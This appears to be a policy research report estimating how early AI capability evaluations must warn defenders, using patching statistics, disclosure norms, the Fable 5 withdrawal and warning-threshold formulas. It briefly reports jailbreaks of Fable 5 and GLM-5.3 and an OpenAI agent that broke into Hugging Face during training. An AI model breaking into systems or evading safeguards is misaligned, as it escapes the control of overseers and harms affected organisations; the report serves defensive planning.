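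Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of hacking ability. That would rule out an open model better than every closed one, but it would allow one that equalled the best closed model on the day of release, so it does not guarantee defenders any minimum lag. The company may also have been thinking of regulation, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

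Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures before the weights came out. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, 11 days after the announcement, the same interval it had planned for Kimi K3. Eleven days is long enough for government testers to measure a hosted model, as they did with Kimi K3 in a week, but far too short for most repairs.

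### From open-weight lag to lead time

The published lags are measured from the closed model's release, which can come some time after its developer detects the capability. For Mythos Preview, counting from detection adds as much as six weeks. If open weights were the only route, a cautious planner could take the shortest recent lag in hacking, four months, and add the time between detection and release. That gives four to five and a half months, or somewhat more if attackers take time to adopt the new model.

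This figure cannot support a 90% requirement, because it comes from a handful of models and leaves out other ways attackers could get the capability. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that they get it within four months through theft, a leak or a jailbreak of a rival's model. A defence that takes four months then has at most an 80% chance of being ready in time, however far open-weight models lag. Outsiders reportedly had access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, and a rival model with a comparable jump in hacking ability was on sale 16 days later. A developer that wants to count on four months has to show that its own security and its competitors' safeguards will hold for that long.

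## Estimating how long defenders need

Whether four months is enough depends on what defenders have to do. A company can switch off a model it hosts within hours. A typical organisation takes about six weeks to finish patching a flaw that attackers are known to exploit, and some machines never receive the patch. Installing patches is usually the slow part of fixing software, because thousands of organisations have to do it separately and the developer who raised the alarm controls none of them.

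### The steps of a response

After a worrying test result, somebody has to confirm it, decide what to do, tell the people who can act, build a defence and install it. Some of these steps can overlap, so the response time is the total time taken by the slowest chain of steps that must be done one after another.

Suppose an evaluator takes four days to confirm that a model can exploit a flaw, managers take three days to decide what to do, and telling the manufacturer takes another day. The manufacturer then writes a patch in 14 days and customers install it in 43. Done one after another, these steps take 65 days. If the evaluator tells the manufacturer on the first day, the manufacturer can write the patch while the evaluator and managers are still confirming and deciding, and the total falls to 58 days. Halving the installation time would save about three weeks. Customers can prepare by finding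 out which of their machines will need the patch before it is ready.

Deciding can take the longest when experts disagree about whether to act. Defenders spent most of eight months deciding whether to publish the H5N1 papers, and the Paraphrase Project's team fixed its first flaw long before it decided what to publish. Defenders can also take an emergency measure before confirming the result, provided the measure is easy to undo.

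### How long patching takes

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts the median time to fully fix a known exploited vulnerability at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier, which probably explains much of the slowdown.

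The 43-day median probably underestimates response time. If organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, the median most likely covers only those. Leaving out cases that are still open makes both lead time and response time look shorter, so a planner will be too cautious about lead time but overconfident about response time.

The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for the study, and its analysis tracks each flaw on each machine from the day CISA lists it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open after 28 days in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of a fix. It also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure. This is most likely shorter than the 43-day figure because it covers one flaw on one machine, while 43 days is how long an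 organisation needs to reach its last machine.

The right figure therefore depends on what share of machines must be patched. If half is enough, nine days is about right. If 90% must be patched, the response takes far longer than 28 days, because the share of open cases levels off at about 9%.

Verizon suggests that these records may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process that relies on human checks and approvals can go. Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap, but Abbasi's company sells security software and would benefit from that conclusion. A heavier workload would explain the figures just as well, since the number of cases rose by 78% in a year and organisations had been getting faster until then.

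Automatic updates are much quicker. Windows Autopatch offers a patch to 90% of devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues report that Mozilla has moved Firefox's smaller releases from monthly to roughly weekly. In both cases, one company controls the software and can send fixes straight to its users.

Weak settings can last longer than software flaws. Verizon found that outside suppliers took about a month to fix half of the cases in which two-step login was missing or badly set up on their cloud accounts, and almost eight months to fix half of the cases of weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. An AI agent that is good at guessing passwords doesn't need a software flaw, so manufacturers can't stop it with a patch.

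Disconnecting from the internet is often the quickest defence for equipment that accepts updates only from its manufacturer or has to run without interruption. Xiao and colleagues also recommend rewriting important programs in languages that prevent whole classes of memory errors. That would leave fewer flaws to patch, but it is likely to take years for large programs.

### The three-day deadline

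On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets patching deadlines for US federal agencies. It did so partly because AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Civilian agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is requiring matching rules by the same date.

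An agency has to answer four questions. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws? Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network? Can attackers automate the whole attack? Would they gain total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to five rules.

| Answers | Deadline |
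|---|---|
| At least three are yes | 3 days |
| The flaw is in the catalogue, and at most one other answer is yes | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, but outsiders can reach the machine and one other answer is yes | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, and either outsiders can reach the machine or attackers can automate the attack, with no other reason for a shorter deadline | 60 days |
| Not in the catalogue, out of outsiders' reach and not automatable | Next major upgrade |

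If attackers are already exploiting the flaw to gain total control, and the answer to a third question is also yes, the agency must check within the same three days whether attackers have already broken in. For the most urgent cases, CISA recommends that staff work out what is affected within two hours of the listing, secure evidence and apply critical patches within 24 hours, and report on any intrusion within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

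The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It adds that the three-day deadline assumes a patch or other remedy already exists, so it covers little more than installation. The directive is more realistic than that suggests, though, because it concentrates effort on a small share of flaws. CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws fell into the three-day class, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Paubox. Verizon's 43 days is still the better guide to what most organisations do, since the deadlines are only targets.

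Disconnecting a machine can also extend the deadline for fixing a flaw in it. If a flaw gives total control of an exposed machine, but nobody has exploited it and attackers can't automate its use, it must be fixed within 14 days. Once outsiders can no longer reach the machine, the same flaw can wait until the next major upgrade. A flaw with four yes answers keeps its three-day deadline even after the machine is disconnected.

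### Coordinated disclosure, from software to AI

People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, and the maintainer confirms it and writes a patch. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator can pass the report to all the affected companies. The finder publishes the details once a patch is out or an agreed period, commonly 90 days, has passed. The deadline gives a slow company a reason to finish the patch.

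Those 90 days cover confirming the flaw and building the patch, but not installing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, normally waits another 30 days after a patch is released before publishing the details, which is less than Verizon's 43-day median for installing one. If the manufacturer uses its full 90 days and customers then take 43, a typical organisation is safe after 133 days. Many patches take much less than 90 days to write, but the 43-day median leaves out organisations that never finish installing them.

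In 2024 O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a similar system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, based on interviews with 66 experts. Reports could come from the developer, an evaluator it hires, an independent researcher or a government institute. They would go to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government, which would sort them and send the serious ones to the agencies able to act. CISA would lead on attacks against infrastructure, for example, while a biological threat might go to health officials and to companies that make DNA. Other AI developers and companies that rent out computing power could also receive warnings, since they may be able to block the same misuse.

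According to the proposal, people who discover a dangerous capability have reasons to keep quiet. A developer may fear that the government will leak its trade secrets. A researcher who shows that a model can work out classified information may have committed a crime by running the test. Legal protection would therefore shorten the response, because consulting lawyers before reporting delays every later step.

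One of the proposal's invented scenarios closely resembles what happened with Mythos Preview two years later, but it overestimates how much time defenders would have. In the scenario, a developer discovers during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, the developer tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and patch flaws. An adversary builds a similar model a year later and achieves very little with it. In reality, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview within eight months, when most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

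### Where the software analogy breaks down

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company can remove the flaw. A dangerous capability may exist in several developers' models, and no developer can remove it from another's. Organisations outside AI, such as hospitals or waterworks, may also have to provide the defence. The Paraphrase Project involved few software makers, so it was unusually close to an ordinary software case.

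This weakens the case for a fixed 90-day limit. A manufacturer that misses the deadline for fixing a software flaw faces embarrassment and angry customers, so it has a reason to hurry. An evaluator who publishes on day 90 that a chatbot can teach novices to grow a pathogen embarrasses the chatbot's developer but does not speed up a vaccine. Publishing only when a named defence is ready would be safer, but rivals keep working while the warning stays secret, and a coordinator with no deadline could withhold a report for years. A fixed date for reviewing the decision, with a duty to explain any further delay, would keep some of the pressure without forcing publication.

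The warning itself can also inform attackers. A leak about a capability is less immediately useful to a criminal than a leak about a flaw, because the criminal still needs a model that has the capability. On the other hand, a capability that threatens many products requires warning many more people. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^n.

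That is 33% with 40 recipients and 87% with 200. The coordinator could limit the damage by telling most recipients what to fix but not how the model attacks it.

Choosing whom to tell also takes time. Eight weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and wider access in June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 further organisations, the government approved it, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, officials suspected one of the newcomers, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Defenders left off such a list start later, but including doubtful organisations makes officials less willing to approve others.

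### Reporting deadlines

Developers already have some legal deadlines for reporting safety incidents to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

These deadlines limit only one step of the response, and they usually start too late to create lead time. California's law defines an incident as an event such as a catastrophe that a model helped cause or a loss of control that injures someone. A test showing that a model could cause such harm is not an incident by itself. A report filed after an attack may still help defenders stop the next one.

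Some reporting is voluntary. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government "quickly" about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, without specifying a number of hours. An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in which Anthropic will also take part. The clearinghouse could become the sort of coordinator the 2024 proposal recommended, but its stated scope is software flaws, which is narrower than dangerous capabilities in AI models.

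### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fastest government response to an AI capability so far began on 11 June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials during a call about another matter that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon had already promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the two spoke the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

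| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the government about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
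| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The government issued the order about a day after Amazon's warning, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. The order barred only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. But Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, so the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days.

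The two sides disagree about how the day went, but the interval is about a day on either account. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. The presidential adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw a national security threat.

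A government that knew less would probably have needed longer. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and the dispute over Mythos access had already damaged trust in Anthropic. Officials had also known the planned release date and had not objected, so they had already gone through most of the delay that an unexpected problem would cause.

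The legal route was quick too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis for the order. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and the department had often done so for chip exports to China. The department published neither the order nor its reasons. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, considered the order's legal basis very shaky, so another company might challenge the next order in court and delay it.

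In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day the order arrived, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a process would catch more mistakes, but it would take longer than a day unless the government settled in advance what evidence it needed and who would examine it.

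In this case the government acted before it confirmed the finding. Officials, Anthropic and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, and Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

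Acting before confirmation is reasonable when waiting could be disastrous and the measure is reversible. Withdrawing the models was reversible, but if Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online, it protected almost nobody. It also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find flaws, and the first to regain access waited two weeks. A full review took two weeks, but a rough comparison can apparently be done within a day, since Anthropic reported on the day of the order that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same ability. Such a comparison could have shown beforehand that the withdrawal might protect few people.

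### From hours to years

The table sorts the main responses by how long they have taken, or are likely to take where nobody has finished one.

| Typical time | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Suspend a hosted model | Under five hours from the written order for Fable 5 |
| Days to two weeks | Send a finished patch to centrally managed computers, or update existing DNA-screening software | 7 to 11 days for Windows Autopatch; a week or two for the Paraphrase Project's first fix |
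| Weeks | Retrain a safeguard, or finish installing a patch across an organisation | About 18 days for Fable 5; a median of 43 days in Verizon's study |
| Months | Build and install a patch under coordinated disclosure, or correct weak passwords and permissions | Up to 133 days at a typical organisation; almost eight months to correct half |
| Years | Write permanent research rules, create a new kind of screening or replace equipment that cannot take updates | More than six years for rules after the H5N1 papers; seven or eight for DNA screening |

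The quick responses mostly limit access to one model, while the slow ones protect against attackers using any model. A developer can therefore suspend access to gain time for patching, but only against attackers who depend on its model. For a single software flaw, a planner should allow a little over four months for a typical organisation, or about six weeks if a patch already exists. If a model finds thousands of flaws at once, defenders need more than seven months, judging by Project Glasswing's backlog. Planners can't estimate when the last 9% of machines will be patched, so a requirement that includes them has to rely on disconnecting or replacing them.

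## Calculating the lead time an evaluation must deliver

A response that takes six months needs a warning at least six months before misuse. Nobody knows when misuse will occur, so a requirement must include a minimum probability that the response will finish before misuse occurs. A planner can use that probability to work out the latest date on which the warning would still be useful.

### The procedure

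1. Name the misuse: who does what, to which systems, and which event counts as the first case.
2. List every route by which that person could get the capability.
3. For each route, estimate the chance that it is still closed after a given time, and add any time attackers need between gaining access and misusing it.
4. Estimate the response time for the systems that must be safe.
5. Choose q, the probability that the response finishes first.
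6. Work out how much earlier the warning has to come.

The last step means finding the smallest s for which

Pr(L + s > R) ≥ q,

where L is the lead time with detection at its present date, R is the response time and s is the extra warning. Detecting the capability s months earlier adds s months to the lead time, provided attackers don't learn of it sooner as well.

Defining the misuse too vaguely can make the rest of the calculation wrong. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI, but that the attackers' tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. These attacks end the lead time only if the misuse is defined as broadly as "attacks with AI help".

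The response time should include the wait until officials are willing to act. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) divides a crisis scenario into successive points in time and assesses whether, at each one, a well-meaning government would know that it should use a given response and agree to do so. If officials would agree only after a second test, R includes the time until that test is done.

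The calculated lead time also goes out of date. Commey recommends reopening a release decision when a foreign developer publishes new weights, the cost of running models falls sharply, users remove a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deliver the protection they promised. These events are also good reasons to recalculate the lead time.

### Why the fastest route decides

Attackers need only one open route, so the lead time is the shortest of the times for all the routes. Suppose there are three independent routes, and each has a 90% chance of staying closed for six months. The chance that all three stay closed is

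0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

For a 90% chance that all three routes stay closed, each would need a 96.5% chance of staying closed. Improving only one route helps little. If a developer raises its security against theft from 90% to 99% and the other two routes stay at 90%, the overall chance rises only to 80%.

The routes may not be independent, because a public demonstration could encourage both theft and imitation. The overall chance would be 90% if the three routes always opened together, and 70% if no two ever opened in the same six months. Wrongly assuming independence therefore matters less here than leaving out a route, and attackers do use several. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

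### A six-month response and a lag of four to seven months

The main example uses AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. Assume, for illustration, that defenders detect the capability the day a closed model comes out, that an open-weight model is the only other way to get it, and that misuse starts as soon as one has it. Assume also that the lag is equally likely to be anything from four to seven months.

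A six-month response then finishes first only if the lag falls in the last month of that three-month range, which has a probability of one third. For a 90% chance of finishing first, the response has to end by the first tenth of the range, so it can take at most 4 + 0.3 = 4.3 months. If defenders can't shorten the response, detection has to come 6 − 4.3 = 1.7 months before the closed model's release.

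The next table changes one assumption at a time. The estimate of six to seven months comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Assumption | Chance that a six-month response finishes first | Longest response at 90% | Extra warning for a six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of 4 to 7 months | 33% | 4.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Lag of 6 to 7 months | 100% | 6.1 months | None |
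| Equal weight on both ranges | 67% | 4.6 months | 1.4 months |
| Lag of 4 to 7 months, then two weeks of preparation by attackers | 50% | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| Lag of 4 to 7 months, and a 5% chance that thieves take the model on release day | 32% | 4.2 months | 1.8 months |

A six-month response has a one-in-three chance of success under the shorter estimate of the lag and is certain to succeed under the longer one. The longest safe response changes much less when the two estimates get equal weight, because it depends on the short end of the range. A planner who isn't sure the longer estimate is right should therefore stay close to 4.3 months.

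The history of Mythos Preview fits the example fairly well. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong exploit-writing ability, was available by 29 September. A six-month response starting at the announcement would have finished on 7 October, at least a week too late. A 4.3-month response would have finished in mid-August, when Z.ai was still offering GLM-5.3 only to selected partners. GLM-5.3's safeguards would have added little time, since simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts in Anthropic's simulated tests.

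An extra 1.7 months of warning would have meant detecting the capability by about 16 February. Anthropic's staff first used an early version of the model on 24 February, so the warning would have had to come from a test during training or from an earlier model.

Testing takes time too. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). That is about 0.9 months, so a test whose result is needed 1.7 months before release must begin 2.6 months before release. In a shorter evaluation, testers would mostly find obvious weaknesses and could miss the capability.

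The time to allow for attackers' preparation is harder to estimate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that patient attackers scout their targets, wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. This work leaves few traces, so investigators usually start with the break-in, and there is no good record of how long preparation takes. The NCSC's reports don't provide one either. On 3 November, officials warned that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. Neither statement dates a first misuse, so the safest allowance is zero until someone measures preparation time.

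### Choosing the probability

The 90% used in the examples is a choice. Earlier warnings rest on weaker evidence, so more of them are false, and at some point the false alarms do more harm than the prevented misuse would have done.

False alarms can do harm. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days when it was withdrawn over a jailbreak that Anthropic judged minor. A rushed patch can also do damage, and Lawfare gives the example of the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. Each false alarm also makes people slower to act on the next warning, which lengthens R.

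Suppose each false alarm costs $4 million. As in the main example, the response takes six months and the lag is four to seven months. The table shows the expected cost per real danger from false alarms and from misuse that occurs before the response is ready. It leaves out the cost of responding to the real danger, which is the same in every row.

| Warning before release | Response finishes first | False alarms per real danger | Cost if misuse does $20 million of harm | If $100 million | If $1 billion |
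|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.5 | $15 million | $69 million | $669 million |
| 1 month | 67% | 1 | **$11 million** | $37 million | $337 million |
| 1.7 months | 90% | 3 | $14 million | **$22 million** | $112 million |
| 2 months | 100% | 6 | $24 million | $24 million | **$24 million** |

With $100 million at stake, 90% is the best of these choices. Going from 90% to 100% would remove a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million, which is worth $10 million, but would add three false alarms costing $12 million in total. For a misuse that does $20 million of harm, 67% is enough. If the harm is $1 billion, even six false alarms cost little by comparison.

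The number of false alarms is the hardest figure to get, because few developers have enough past warnings to count. A planner with only a rough guess can still work out how wrong it would have to be to change the choice. In the $100 million column, 90% stops being the best choice if a two-month warning brings fewer than 5.5 false alarms instead of six, so the choice is close. In the $1 billion column, a two-month warning remains best with up to 27 false alarms.

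Sometimes no practical plan gives defenders a 90% chance of deploying protection before adversaries get a substitute. In the illustrative baseline of Commey's model, selected defenders need about five months on average to deploy their protection, and adversaries need about 13 months to get a substitute. The policy that does best overall gives defenders the AI model 1.72 years before the public, but protection still comes first only about 72% of the time. A longer delay would hardly raise that, so a regulator who insisted on 90% would have to ask for faster deployment.

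Defenders can lose less to a false alarm by splitting the response into stages. If the first 1.7 months of a six-month response consist of finding out which machines are affected and whom to call, defenders can start that work on weak evidence and leave the expensive steps until the result is firmer.

### A published software flaw

Defenders have no usable lead time after publication if attackers can exploit an N-day within hours. If an AI model writes the exploit in 12 hours and an organisation needs 43 days, the median in Verizon's study, to install the patch, a warning on the day of publication comes 42.5 days too late. Even a service that installs patches automatically within 11 days would be too slow.

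Lee's Firefox exploits were built from fixes that had not yet shipped, so the danger can start before a patch reaches anyone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the exploits covered six releases of the browser, which has more than 200 million users.

So the warning has to come before publication. Giving customers the patch that early would reveal the flaw, but they can turn on automatic updates, disconnect machines that don't need to be online and list the ones that will need the patch. Software makers can keep a fix out of their public code until the update is ready to ship. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, waiting would have removed a median of 19 days of exposure.

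None of this work requires knowing the particular flaw. An evaluation that shows, months ahead, that models can turn patches into exploits therefore gives useful lead time for every later flaw, even though a warning about any single flaw would come too late.

### A biological capability

The calculation fails in biology because there is no usable lead time. DNA screening took seven or eight years to create, while past findings support a lead time of no more than four months at 90% for a model that gives novices the missing skill. Taken literally, these figures mean that a warning would have to come about seven years before the capability exists, and no test of a model can provide that.

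The planner can instead ask how likely the harm must be before the response is worth its cost. A response is worth starting when

probability of the harm > cost of the response / harm it would avert.

Suppose a new defence costs $1 billion and would avert half the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe. It is worth starting if the chance of such a catastrophe is more than 0.2%. Biology specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the yearly risk rises by 1.2 percentage points once AI matches a top team of virologists. Even if they overestimated the increase tenfold, two years of it would add up to more than 0.2%.

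These forecasts may be wrong, but the decision depends mostly on severity, not on a measured average of past lead times. A requirement for such a capability should therefore list the defences that must be in place before release, and state that developers must start on them when they can no longer rule the capability out. It shouldn't set a fixed number of months, because nobody knows how many are needed.

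First misuse is also too strict a deadline for some biological defences. A stockpiled treatment still saves lives after an attack has begun, while a check on DNA orders is useless once the attacker has the DNA. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* handles this by finding the last point in the scenario before a response becomes less effective or more harmful, then assessing whether the response could be ready by then. A planner can use that point as each defence's deadline instead of first misuse, and prioritise the defences with the earliest deadlines.

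### When lead time and response time are related

The calculation so far assumes a known response time. If the response is equally likely to take anything from five to seven months, and the lag is still four to seven months, the extra warning needed for a 90% chance of finishing the response in time rises from 1.7 months to 1.9. Using pessimistic values for both, 6.8 months for the response and 4.3 for the lag, would overshoot that target. It would require 2.5 months of extra warning and give a 98% chance, because a slow response and a short lag rarely coincide when the two are unrelated.

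The answer changes if lead time and response time are related. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a hypothetical case, lead time averages six months and response time averages four, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 months.

| Correlation | Chance that the response finishes first | Average margin needed for 90% |
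|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (short lead times tend to come with slow responses) | 78% | 3.3 months |
| 0 | 83% | 2.7 months |
| 0.5 (short lead times tend to come with quick responses) | 91% | 1.9 months |

Positive correlation helps here only because defenders are ahead on average. If the averages were swapped, it would cut the defenders' chance from 17% to 9%. If the averages were equal, the chance would be 50% whatever the correlation. *A new unit-bimodal distribution based on correlated Birnbaum-Saunders random variables* (2024) derives the same 50% result for a lopsided distribution often used for failure times, provided the medians are equal.

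The time attackers need and the time defenders need could be correlated positively or negatively. Unusual industrial equipment may take attackers a long time to learn and engineers a long time to fix, which makes the correlation positive. A model that finds thousands of flaws at once makes it negative, because attackers have more flaws to choose from while the people who write and install patches fall behind. Lambert describes a rush of critical disclosures in October 2026 that people called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that it strained the specialists who respond to attacks. The head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. For hacking capabilities, a planner should therefore assume a negative correlation and ask for a wider margin.

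With enough past warnings, nobody would have to estimate the correlation between the time to protection and the time to misuse, because a count of how often protection came first would already reflect it. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) similarly calculates the probability for two dependent times by tracking only which event comes first. Confirming that protection comes first 90% of the time would take 29 comparable cases, and far fewer exist so far for AI capabilities.

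### When the warning brings misuse forward

Suppose that in the main example an announcement spurs rivals to release the open-weight model a month earlier, shortening the lag to three to six months. A six-month response would then never finish first. For a 90% chance of finishing first, the response would have to take at most 3.3 months, or detection would have to come 2.7 months before release instead of 1.7.

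An announcement can also speed up the response, because more people learn that they have work to do. If it cuts the response from six months to four and a half, the chance of finishing before misuse is 50%, compared with 33% if the developer says nothing. The extra warning needed for a 90% chance falls to 1.2 months. In this example, announcing is worthwhile if it shortens the response more than it shortens the lead time.

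A developer can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and disclosure by first telling the people who can fix the problem and announcing it publicly later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The developer should keep it private only while those people are making progress that an announcement would endanger. After that, secrecy delays everyone else's response, and each further week increases the chance of a leak.

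## Designing evaluations that warn early enough

To have six months to respond to Mythos Preview, defenders needed a warning 1.7 months before the announcement, when Anthropic's staff had not yet begun using the model. A thorough evaluation takes about four weeks, so testers would have had to start around 19 January 2026, on an unfinished version.

Evaluators can get an earlier warning in several ways.

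| Method | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test during training and before internal use | Secure test environments, staff and computing power | The finished model does better than the version tested |
| Test more often | More staff and computing power, or less thorough tests | Rushed testers miss the capability |
| Set the early-warning threshold lower | More false alarms | A model jumps past the threshold and the dangerous level at once |
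| Forecast from simpler tasks | Extra tests, and research into what they predict | The simpler skill appears too late, or never leads to the dangerous one |

### Testing earlier and more often

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that harm can now begin before a model's public release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A model that pursues the wrong goals could cause harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Hugging Face. Early tests therefore need secure surroundings, which take time and computing power. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model's activity takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity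 itself.

An unfinished model may do worse than the finished one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI tested first. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A low score on one version therefore doesn't show that the next is safe. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that US agencies buying frontier models require recurring tests and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

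Frequent testing can make each test less thorough. Anthropic's first safety policy required tests every three months. The company finished one round in 2024 three days late because its staff spent the extra time getting better performance out of the model (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The tests probably improved, but a capability that appeared just after one of them could now go unnoticed for twice as long. A developer could avoid much of this trade-off by running a quick automated test on every saved version of a model, and a full evaluation whenever the score rises sharply.

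### Turning months into a threshold

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

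At the faster rate, models reach half the dangerous task length 4.7 months before they reach the full length. But a model may cross the halfway point the day after a test. With tests every three months, nobody would find out for another three months, which leaves 1.7 months of warning. More generally, let w be the warning defenders need, i the longest time between tests and T the doubling time, all in months. The threshold then has to be at this fraction of the dangerous task length:

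2^(−(w + i)/T)

The table gives the result for 1.7 months of warning.

| Longest time between tests | How early the threshold must come | Threshold if ability doubles every 4.7 months | Threshold if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (continuous testing) | 1.7 months | 78% | 86% |
| 1 month | 2.7 months | 67% | 79% |
| 3 months | 4.7 months | 50% | 67% |
| 6 months | 7.7 months | 32% | 51% |

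Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably do 12 hours of expert work. With tests every three months, the warning threshold is six hours at the faster rate and eight hours at the slower one. If each test also takes four weeks to produce a result, the warning thresholds drop to about 5.3 and 7.4 hours.

An outdated doubling time can leave no warning. An evaluator who trusted the November estimate would have set the warning threshold at eight hours. If ability was actually doubling every 4.7 months, models would go from eight hours to 12 in less than three months. In the worst case, the test that showed a model had crossed the threshold would come about a week after the model had become dangerous.

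A lower threshold causes more false alarms and makes defenders start work earlier. With tests every six months, the threshold falls to about a third of the dangerous length. If a test happens to take place on the day capability crosses the threshold, defenders start six months earlier than they need to.

The trend doesn't depend much on any single model. AISI found that leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the threshold between 45% and 52%. Results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

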